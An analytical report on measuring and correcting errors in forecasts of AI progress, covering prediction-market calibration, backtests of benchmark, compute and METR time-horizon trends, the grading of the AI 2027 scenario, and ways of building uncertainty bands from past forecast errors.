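The good overall result doesn't show that AI prices are well calibrated either, because AI is too small a part of the data. Suppose one in a thousand of the contracts priced at 70% is about AI, and only half of those events happen. If all the other contracts are perfectly calibrated, 69.98% of the events priced at 70% will happen, which is too close to 70% to reveal that the AI prices were 20 points too high. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), sport makes up about 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi, while sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket.

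Calibration does vary by subject. Le studied 353 million trades on the two exchanges and, for Kalshi, fitted a correction for each of six subjects at different horizons:

ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the market price and p* the corrected probability. The number a shifts all the log-odds up or down. If b is above 1, the prices were too close to 50% and the correction moves them outwards, and if b is below 1, they were too extreme.

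For contracts more than a month from their end, b was 1.73 in politics and 0.96 in entertainment. If a is zero, a price of 70 cents means a probability of 81% in politics but 69% in entertainment. None of the six subjects is technology. Le could not accurately predict the corrections for one subject from the others, so an AI forecaster can't just use a correction from politics or sport.

A correction for AI alone would need many resolved AI contracts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) reports a correction fitted to 178 resolved Polymarket contracts and concludes that 178 were too few to establish a bias. In the group with the largest discrepancy, 33 contracts had an average price of about 25 cents, and only 12% of the events happened. That gap is just 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence of bias when it is the largest among ten groups.

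### Correcting a full distribution

Numeric forecasts need a different correction, which uses the same percentiles as the Open Philanthropy analysis. A forecaster can apply it in three steps:

1. For each past question, record the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome fell. If the forecast gave a 90% chance of a score no higher than 55%, and the score was 55%, record 90.
2. Compare these percentiles with an even spread. Too many near both 0 and 100 mean that the ranges were too narrow, too many in the middle mean that they were too wide, and too many near 100 mean that the forecasts were too low.
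3. Replace each stated percentile in a new forecast with the share of past outcomes that fell at or below it.

If F(y) is the stated probability of a result no higher than y, and R(u) is the share of past outcomes that fell at or below percentile u of their forecasts, the corrected probability is R(F(y)).

Suppose a platform has 20 resolved questions about benchmark scores, and six outcomes fell above the stated 90th percentile. Two would be normal. If the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. The platform now publishes a forecast for a new benchmark with a median of 40%. The second column of this table uses the old outcomes to correct it:

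| Stated percentile | Past outcomes at or below it, out of 20 | Corrected percentile | Score at this point in the new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1 | 5th | 27% |
| 25th | 2 | 10th | 33% |
| 50th | 6 | 30th | 40% |
| 75th | 10 | 50th | 48% |
| 90th | 14 | 70th | 55% |
| 98th | 18 | 90th | 64% |

The median rises from 40% to 48%, and the 80% range (10th to 90th percentile) shifts from 27–55% to 33–64%. The chance of a score above 55% rises from 10% to 30%.

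The corrected range still depends on how unsure the forecaster was about the question, unlike a fixed-width band around a single number. If the platform publishes a wider forecast for an unfamiliar benchmark, the corrected range will be wider too.

But 20 outcomes give only a rough correction. Six out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 12% to 54%, even if the outcomes are independent. The new 90th percentile depends on the few highest outcomes, so one more surprise could change it a lot. A cautious forecaster might apply only part of the correction until more questions resolve.

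The method also can't put probability where the original forecast had none. If the platform's forecast gave no probability to scores above 70%, the corrected forecast would give them none either, however often such forecasts had failed. Relabelling percentiles helps little with a miss as far out in the tail as the one on MATH in 2022, and adding the size of past errors to the forecast works better.

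The Open Philanthropy tournament also shows the problem with pooling subjects. The percentiles were too high for benchmarks and too low for computing power, so a correction fitted to all 69 questions would have changed little and left both biases in place.

### What markets add and what they lack

Markets can supply forecasts for this method at almost any horizon, because their prices change whenever people trade. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026. The price implied a 19% chance after news of an outbreak on a cruise ship, then fell to 5% as alarm faded. An analyst can look up each contract's price 90 days before it ended, which is much cleaner than averaging forecasts over the whole time a question was open.

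The prices of a set of contracts can also form a full probability distribution. For example, Kalshi offers contracts on the next day's highest temperature in a city, each covering a range such as 82–83°F. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compared these prices with public weather forecasts for seven American cities. After one hour of trading, the market's RMSE was already about 10% lower than that of the best public forecast, and the market was more accurate in six of the seven cities.

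Exchanges could offer the same kind of contracts on benchmark scores, but a contract on a benchmark's year-end score would produce only one outcome a year, while the temperature markets produce one per city every day.

So far, AI contracts are few and short-term. Asterisk counted dozens of contracts, with $25 million in trading volume, for predicting which company would have the best model on a given date. Kalshi runs some of these weekly and decides the winner from Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. A good record on such contracts would be weak evidence of accuracy in forecasting AI capabilities a year ahead. Even across all subjects, most of the trading in contracts that Asterisk considered useful was on questions that ended within 90 days.

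Long contracts may also need more trading to be accurate. Asterisk found that, among contracts lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but found no significant relationship for shorter ones. Metaculus does have questions about distant dates, but they often have few forecasters. One question about AI companies' guidelines at the end of 2034 had 18 forecasters, compared with 109 for a question about the best score on an index of AI models in August 2026.

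Insider trading could also distort the error record. According to Asterisk, OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should only make prices more accurate. However, a price that reflects an employee's knowledge of next week's release will have a small error, which is a poor guide to the error in forecasts about models two years away, because nobody has such knowledge about them.

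Disputes over outcomes also add errors to the record that have nothing to do with forecasting. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) describes a Polymarket bet on the war in Ukraine that depended on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War. Someone edited the map without authorisation to show a rapid Russian advance, and a few traders made a 33,000% return. *Mantic Monday* takes a milder view and says the exchanges have handled disputes about as well as they could.

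AI benchmarks can lead to similar but less conspicuous disputes. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher on FrontierMath in the company's own test than in Epoch AI's, so a contract with a threshold between the two scores could have paid out either way, depending on which test its rules specified.

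## How large are the errors of trend extrapolation?

Over about a year, extrapolated trends have missed AI results by roughly as much as human forecasters have, and often in the same direction. Over longer periods, the error depends mostly on which years of data the analyst fitted. One well-known trend in training compute overshot by a factor of thousands within six years, while the best-known trend in METR time horizons fell short by a factor of almost four within two years.

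### How a backtest works

Analysts usually test AI trends by extending a trend from a past date and comparing it with what happened next. This is backtesting, also called hindcasting, which Farmer and Lafond did with technology costs. Repeating the test from later dates gives more forecast errors to study. An analyst can get dozens of errors from a few years of data in an afternoon, while a yearly survey gives one per benchmark per year.

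Backtests are vulnerable to hindsight. The curve is fitted without the later data, but the analyst has usually seen the whole series before choosing the curve, the starting year and the benchmark. Any choice that happens to suit the later data makes the errors smaller than a real forecaster's would have been. Forecasts published before the outcome don't have this problem, so a few of them can be worth more than a long list of backtested errors.

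### Benchmark scores

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted S-shaped curves of score against training compute on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and extended them to models with ten times as much compute. The typical error was about 6 percentage points for the average score over BIG-Bench's hard tasks, but about 18 for single tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, so a benchmark made of one narrow kind of task needs a wider band than a broad one. Owen knew the larger models' compute when he calculated these errors, but a forecaster has to predict that too.

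Release dates are easier to use than compute, because companies announce release dates but mostly keep compute secret. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score at a given time. Two predict the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The measure is either a model's Elo rating, which comes from users' votes on Arena, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

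For the backtest, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These were the RMSEs for the leading models, in percentage points, over six benchmarks:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
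| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The lowest of the six errors, 8.2 points, is probably too optimistic, because it may be the lowest partly by luck. The average of the six is 12 points. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer ones.

They then used the method based on release dates and Elo ratings to forecast three benchmarks for January 2026, about eleven months ahead. AI Digest's readers had forecast the same benchmarks for almost the same date, so we can compare the two. Errors for the first two benchmarks are in log-odds and those for RE-Bench are in its own units:

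| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Outcome at the end of 2025 | Trend error | Survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.46 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | +0.85 | +1.03 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.03 |

On the first two benchmarks, the trend's errors were nearly the same as the survey's, but slightly smaller both times. The trend did much worse on RE-Bench, but this comparison isn't quite fair because the only results available for the fit came from tests in which nobody had tried hard to get the best out of the models, while the outcome is the best score anyone had achieved.

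The trend's errors were −6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and +16 on Cybench, for an RMSE of 12. A band of plus or minus 9.5 points, the method's error in its own backtest, would have contained the first outcome but not the second. Two outcomes are too few to show whether 9.5 was too small, though errors normally grow with the forecast horizon, and the horizon here was longer than in the backtest.

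Pimpale and colleagues also computed date ranges by resampling their data 10,000 times. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best score was already 1.13 at the end of 2025, so the forecast was too late by about a year or more. The interval contained the outcome, but it was almost eight years wide, and most of that width was after December 2026.

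A single benchmark can support a trend only until scores approach 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this limit by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds into a probability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

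Ho and colleagues backtested the trend using only data up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year. They chose this date as a worst case because it falls just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The small error is encouraging, but it comes from a single cutoff, and future errors could be larger.

### Training compute

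Extrapolating trends in compute has produced far larger errors. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. The largest run it covered was that of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017. If the trend had continued for the 65 months from then until GPT-4's release in March 2023, compute would have doubled 19 times, growing by a factor of more than 500,000. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which is fewer than seven doublings, so the error is about −12 doublings.

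There was a warning sign in 2018 that the trend would not last. Chips were improving much more slowly than tenfold a year, so spending had to make up the difference, and no company can multiply its budget every year for long. The scatter around the fitted line does not reflect this kind of limit, so a band based on it would have missed by a huge margin.

Later estimates of the growth rate were lower. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and others, which found that the compute for large training runs doubled about every nine months. Over the same 65 months, that rate gives seven doublings, which is almost exactly right. However, Sevilla's data cover most of the same period, so the estimate is closer to a description than a forecast.

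In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four to five times a year, doubling every five to six months. That rate may have been too high for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a best guess that, by early 2026, no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If that is correct, the error after a year is about −2 doublings. The group stresses that its uncertainty is extremely wide because companies disclose so little about training. People outside the companies may therefore be unable to tell how wrong a compute forecast was, even after the forecast date has passed.

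These errors are all negative, as were those on the computing questions in the Open Philanthropy tournament, while most errors on language benchmarks are positive. Better algorithms and training methods have evidently made up for the shortfall in compute. A forecaster who used past errors in compute forecasts to set a capability band would shift the band in the wrong direction.

### METR time horizons

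METR's time horizon trend is probably the most closely watched in AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best models' time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2025 it was about an hour. At that rate, it would double 2.9 times in the next 20 months, reaching about 7 hours in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models in that month, an error of +1.9 doublings. The seven-month trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months later.

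Kwa and colleagues also noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024, to a doubling about every four months. Extending that faster trend gives 32 hours, which is only slightly too high. A reader of the paper could therefore have made either a very good forecast or a large error, depending on which years' trend they extended.

The same thing happened again ten months later. When METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks in January, the leading model in its results was Claude Opus 4.5, at 5.3 hours. METR gave three doubling times, each fitted to a different period. The next table extends all five trends to November 2026, counting from the month or day of publication:

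| Trend | Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, fitted since 2019 | 1 hour | 7 months | 7 hours | +1.9 |
| March 2025, fitted since 2024 | 1 hour | 4 months | 32 hours | −0.2 |
| January 2026, fitted since 2019 | 5.3 hours | 196 days | 15 hours | +0.8 |
| January 2026, fitted since 2023 | 5.3 hours | 131 days | 25 hours | +0.1 |
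| January 2026, fitted since 2024 | 5.3 hours | 89 days | 54 hours | −1.0 |

Nobody could have known which row would turn out best. In March 2025 the faster trend rested on about a year of data, so a cautious forecaster had good reason to prefer the longer series. Someone who chose a middle value between the two trends, as Todd says he often did, would have forecast about 15 hours and missed by 0.8 doublings. An analyst who builds an error record from trends has to decide beforehand how to choose the fitting period, and then count every error that rule produces. Otherwise the record will contain only the rows that look best in hindsight.

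The confidence intervals reported with the fits don't solve this problem. For the original tasks, METR gives an interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time since 2019. Starting from a one-hour time horizon in March 2025, that gives about 7 to 14 hours for November 2026, well short of the actual 27 hours. The interval allows for a different sample of tasks and test runs, but not for a change in the pace of progress. The interval for the trend since 2023, extended from January 2026, gives 19 to 36 hours, which does contain the outcome.

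*The Customer Is the Builder (2026)*, a paper on the software business, uses METR's data to project when AI will manage tasks that take a person a week, a month or a year. Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times and, as the paper notes, leave out uncertainty about the tasks. It also fits the trend only to models released before the rise of coding agents and compares the result with later models. The paper follows METR's practice of excluding models with time horizons above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the fit, but in a record of forecast errors it would remove the outcomes furthest above the trend.

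Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale, which combines many benchmarks, predicts METR time horizons fairly well, so we can score its trend here too. A model with capability score C has a predicted time horizon of exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes, so a year of progress at 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. Adding one year of progress to GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives 23 hours for late 2026. Starting from the fitted line, which was slightly higher, gives 33 hours. The actual time horizon was 27 hours, so the error after a year was at most about 0.3 doublings in either direction. Their published forecast is a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, and can't be scored for another two years.

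### How much of the error comes from the measurements

Part of the +1.9 doublings may not be forecasting error, because METR changed its tasks between the forecast and the outcome. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set had too few long tasks. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

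The January revision gives an idea of how much a new set of tasks can change the estimates. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. If the November tasks had inflated the latest result by the same 55%, the comparable figure would be about 17 hours, and the seven-month trend would still have been too low by 1.3 doublings.

Revisions to METR's estimates can also change the result of a backtest. Suppose a forecast starts from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and uses a seven-month doubling time to predict the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 23 months later. With the original estimates, the prediction is 53 minutes and the result is 56, an error of less than a tenth of a doubling. With the revised estimates, the prediction is 34 minutes and the result is 60, an error of +0.8 doublings. Even the first comparison isn't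 a fair test, since the seven-month rate was fitted to data that included both models.

Individual measurements are noisy as well. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, or roughly one doubling either way. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Noise of this size could account for the difference between errors of 0.1 and 0.8 doublings in the table, but it is less likely to account for an error of 1.9.

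A measurement mistake that multiplies all time horizons by the same factor cancels out of the forecast error because it affects the starting point and the outcome equally, but the effect of changing the tasks between the two remains. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic mistake in those times could move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

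A subtler problem with counting errors in doublings is that not every doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An error of one doubling in the short range represents less progress than the same error above an hour, so errors from 2023 and 2024 may not be a good guide to current errors.

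All these errors are on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those AI manages inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google, a gap of about five doublings and larger than any error in the table. Part of the gap may arise because he infers METR time horizons from another capability index and because some of the real tasks were impossible to complete as described. Even so, a forecaster can't use errors on METR's tasks to set the width of a band for AI's usefulness in a company.

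### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes many forecasts at once. In it, AI takes over coding by early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. To grade the scenario, the group converted each quantitative prediction into a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the scenario.

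The leading AI company's valuation grew at about a third of the pace the scenario predicted. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took six months, reaching that valuation in October. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

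The group averaged the multipliers within categories and then across them, and concluded that progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It then used this figure to correct the scenario's dates. The takeoff originally begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The correction assumes that the error is proportional to the horizon, so an event predicted twice as far ahead will be late by twice as much.

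The choice of average matters a lot. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute and most of those were on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With 84%, the takeoff would end in mid-2028, a year earlier than with 65%. The group preferred to weight categories because it considers compute less informative than direct measures of capability. That reason is sensible, but the group made the judgement behind the 65% figure after the results were known.

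A single entry could also change substantially depending on what counted as the forecast. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had shown to readers. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. An error record has to use the published curve, since readers relied on it.

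Later estimates of the pace are higher. Todd's figure for the 18 months to October 2026 is 70–90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put one measure five months ahead of the scenario. They started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the world took 19 months to reach a point that the scenario reaches in 24, the pace multiplier on this measure is about 1.26.

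This doesn't replace the 65%, because it concerns one measure at one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. But it shows how quickly a correction can go out of date. The group's review of 2025 had found that AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule. Someone who used the 65% rule to delay every date in early 2026 would have moved the forecast away from the evidence that followed.

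The new estimate was also unlikely under the group's own statistical model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. If the new estimate is right, the outcome fell above the 96th percentile of that forecast. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's parameters and structure but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

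### Trends and people on time horizons

Forecasters on the LEAP panel could have used METR's trends, because METR had published all three doubling times from the January revision before the panel answered its time-horizon question in April and May 2026. The question concerned 80% reliability, but METR finds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. From the starting figure of 1.5 hours, eight months of growth gives these forecasts for the end of the year:

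| Source | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 3.5 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 5.5 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 10 hours |
| LEAP experts | 3.4 hours |
| LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours |

If the result is six hours, which Todd considered on track in October, extrapolating the trend since 2023 will be off by about 0.1 doublings and the experts will be off by about 0.8. But extrapolating the trend since 2024 will be off by almost as much as the experts, in the other direction. The advantage of extrapolation over the experts therefore depends on fitting the trend from 2023, which is easier to recognise as the right choice now than it was in April.

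Individual forecasters have had similar trouble. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published predictions for the year in mid-January, and by early March its forecast of the METR time horizon already seemed clearly too low. An August review of ten other predictions, on subjects from video games to wedding planning, concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. The errors again varied by subject, with mathematics well ahead of the forecast and video and logistics roughly on schedule.

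In the Persuasion Tournament, too, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple trend rule. One possible reason is that many forecasters extend the trend themselves. Both LEAP medians are almost identical to the forecast from the trend since 2019, so many panel members may have been extending the old seven-month doubling. If so, their errors and the trend's are largely the same error. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and a trend fitted to all the data since 2019 gives that change little weight.

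## How is a band computed from the AI record?

Contests and surveys have produced enough one-year forecasts of benchmark scores to compute a rough band from past errors. If the median forecast for next year's score is 60%, a band meant to contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time runs from 40% to 77%. A 90% band runs from 18% to 91%, and its width is determined by a single forecasting error.

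### The procedure

1. Choose a set of forecasts by a fixed rule, before looking at the errors. List every forecast in the set that has come due, with its outcome.
2. Convert forecasts and outcomes to a scale on which equal errors are about equally surprising. For benchmark scores this is log-odds.
3. Group the forecasts by horizon, because errors grow with it.
4. Subtract each forecast from its outcome. If the errors don't average close to zero, decide whether to shift new forecasts by that average.
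5. Take the RMSE of the errors, or rank them by size and pick the one at the required rank.
6. Add this width to the new forecast and subtract it, still in log-odds, then convert both ends back to percentages.
7. Test the method on forecasts that played no part in setting the width.

### Working through the one-year forecasts

AI Digest's 2025 survey gives four errors: −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath. Their squares average 0.42, so the RMSE is 0.65.

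A new forecast of 60% is 0.41 in log-odds. Subtracting and adding 0.65 gives −0.24 and 1.06. A log-odds value x converts back to a probability as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the band runs from 44% to 74%.

Hypermind's forecasts for June 2022 had a similar horizon. Their errors were +1.94 on MATH and +0.45 on MMLU, using the exact MMLU score of 67.5% instead of the rounded 68%. Adding these two errors to the other four raises the RMSE to 0.97 and widens the band to 36–80%. The MATH error alone accounts for two-thirds of the sum of the six squared errors.

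But that contest had four benchmarks, and its forecasts were furthest off on MATH and MMLU. The best score on adversarial CIFAR-10 was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%, and the best score on the video benchmark was 75.3%, against 73.0%. In log-odds, those errors are only −0.18 and +0.12.

| Errors used | Number | Average error | RMSE | Band around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | 4 | +0.27 | 0.65 | 44–74% |
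| Plus MATH and MMLU, 2022 | 6 | +0.58 | 0.97 | 36–80% |
| Plus the contest's other two benchmarks | 8 | +0.43 | 0.84 | 39–78% |

Leaving out the two small errors raised the RMSE by 15% and the average error by more than a third. A forecaster may have a good reason to exclude image and video benchmarks when the new forecast is about a language model, but has to decide that before seeing the errors.

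RE-Bench can be added to the record once its scores are converted to percentages. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible score is about 1.82, the average of the maximum scores on its seven tasks. The forecast of 1.1 is 60% of that maximum and the outcome of 1.13 is 62%, which gives an error of +0.07. Including RE-Bench would lower the RMSE from 0.84 to 0.80.

### Floors, ceilings and revised outcomes

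Log-odds treat 0% and 100% as the ends of the scale, but the real ends can be elsewhere. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options per question, such as MMLU. If 25% counts as zero, the 2022 error on MMLU grows from +0.45 to +0.56.

SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5–10% of its questions are flawed. If 8% can't be solved, the highest possible score is 92%, only four points above the forecast of 88%. Measured against that maximum, the error doubles from −0.55 to −1.10.

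Recorded outcomes can also be revised. When Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result, the error rose from +0.27 to +0.57. The forecast and the outcome may also refer to different versions of OSWorld, because an update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks.

I would not try to fix all of this.

Each adjustment needs its own assumption, and a forecaster who picks the assumptions after seeing the results can make the band noticeably wider or narrower. Using plain log-odds with the latest published outcome is a simple rule that anyone can check.

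### Testing the band on later forecasts

A fair test sets each band using only the errors known when the forecast was made. Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023 allow such a test. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, gives Hypermind's medians at the time as 64.1% on MATH and 72.5% on MMLU. The only errors known then were the contest's four from June 2022, which had an RMSE of 1.00.

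*AI forecasting two years in* reports outcomes of 69.6% and 86.4%, so the new errors were +0.25 and +0.88. Someone setting bands for the 2025 survey would have had six errors, with an RMSE of 0.90.

| Forecast | Median | Band of one RMSE | Outcome | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 40–83% | 69.6% | Yes |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 49–88% | 86.4% | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 75–95% | 80.9% | Yes |
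| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 40–80% | 82% | No |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 38–79% | 72.6% | Yes |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 21–62% | 40.7% | Yes |

Five of the six outcomes fall inside their bands, compared with the four or so expected at 68% coverage. The 2023 MMLU result was far outside the distribution that Hypermind's forecasters gave, but it falls just inside the error-based band because the previous year's misses had made that band so wide. The drawback is that the six bands are 37 percentage points wide on average.

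All ten errors together have an RMSE of 0.81, which gives the band of 40–77% around a forecast of 60%.

More forecasting errors will be known at the end of 2026, and at least one will be large. The LEAP experts forecast 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro. A band around that forecast, computed from the six errors known when the panel answered, would have run from 6% to 29%, but the result will be at least 33%.

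This miss should not be added to the record until the other forecasts for the same date come due. These forecasts include the answers to AI Digest's 2026 survey, which closed in January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's central forecast is the median of the respondents' medians, so the new errors will be comparable with those from 2025.

FrontierMath could be a severe test if the new round includes it. AI had reached 94% on it by September. For a band of ±0.81 to contain that score, the median forecast in January would have had to be at least 87%, and the best score at that time was 40.7%.

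### Shifting the centre or widening the band

The first six errors in the worked example average +0.58, with a standard error of about 0.35. If the errors were independent and the forecasts unbiased, chance would produce an average that far from zero about one time in six. All ten errors average +0.45 with a standard error of 0.22, which is stronger evidence that the forecasts were too low.

If forecasters keep underestimating progress, a band centred on their forecast extends too far down and not far enough up, which is a reason to shift the centre up by their average error. Moving a forecast of 60% up by 0.45 in log-odds puts the centre at 70%. The band then needs to cover only the scatter around the average error and the uncertainty in the average itself, and it runs from 53% to 83%.

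However, the average of the ten errors depends heavily on the one for MATH in 2022. If Minerva had come out a day later, the average would have been +0.19, about one standard error from zero. Other records, such as that of the Open Philanthropy tournament, are also mixed.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already, which is Reifschneider and Tulip's reason for leaving the Federal Reserve's bands centred. Steinhardt listed his past underestimates as a reason to raise his forecasts for 2023, and settled on 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU. We can test what a mechanical shift would have added. The four errors from 2022 averaged +0.58, and the six errors known before the 2025 survey also averaged +0.58. Shifting the later forecasts up by that amount changes their RMSE as follows:

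| Forecasts | RMSE as published | RMSE after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2023 (2 benchmarks) | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Steinhardt, June 2023 (2 benchmarks) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| AI Digest survey, end of 2025 (4 benchmarks) | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The shift would have halved Hypermind's errors, doubled Steinhardt's and left the survey's almost unchanged. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a correction helps only when the forecasters haven't already made it themselves, which is hard for an outsider to know.

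Leaving the centre alone and using the RMSE is therefore the safer choice for now. The RMSE already includes the bias, because its square is the square of the average error plus the variance around that average. In the ten errors, the bias accounts for about a third of that squared value. Publishing the average error next to the band would let readers shift the centre themselves if they think the bias will last.

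### Bands from ranked errors

If errors follow a bell curve, multiplying the RMSE of 0.81 by 1.645 gives a 90% band of 28–85% around a forecast of 60%. That assumption is doubtful because the MATH error is three and a half times the RMSE of the other nine errors, and a bell curve rarely produces such an outlier.

Conformal prediction avoids assuming any particular curve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as needing no assumptions about the forecasting model and only minimal ones about the data. The simplest version ranks the past errors by size, ignoring their signs. For n errors and a permitted miss rate a, the width of the band is the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

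(n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.

If the past errors and the next one are interchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, then the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With ten past errors there are eleven possible places, and only one is beyond the largest past error. A band as wide as the largest past error therefore contains the next outcome with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

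With six errors the same argument gives 6/7, or 86%, so the six errors in the worked example are too few for a finite 90% band. The formula uses the seventh error in order of size, and there are only six. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets the width to infinity in such cases, which for a benchmark means a band from 0 to 100%. A finite band needs at least nine errors for 90% and at least nineteen for 95%.

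The ten errors, ranked by size, are 0.03, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.45, 0.55, 0.57, 0.88, 1.03 and 1.94. For a 70% band, the formula gives 7.7, which rounds up to 8, so the band uses the eighth error, 0.88. Around a forecast of 60%, this gives a band of 38–78%, almost the same as the RMSE band. A 90% band uses the tenth error, 1.94, and runs from 18% to 91%.

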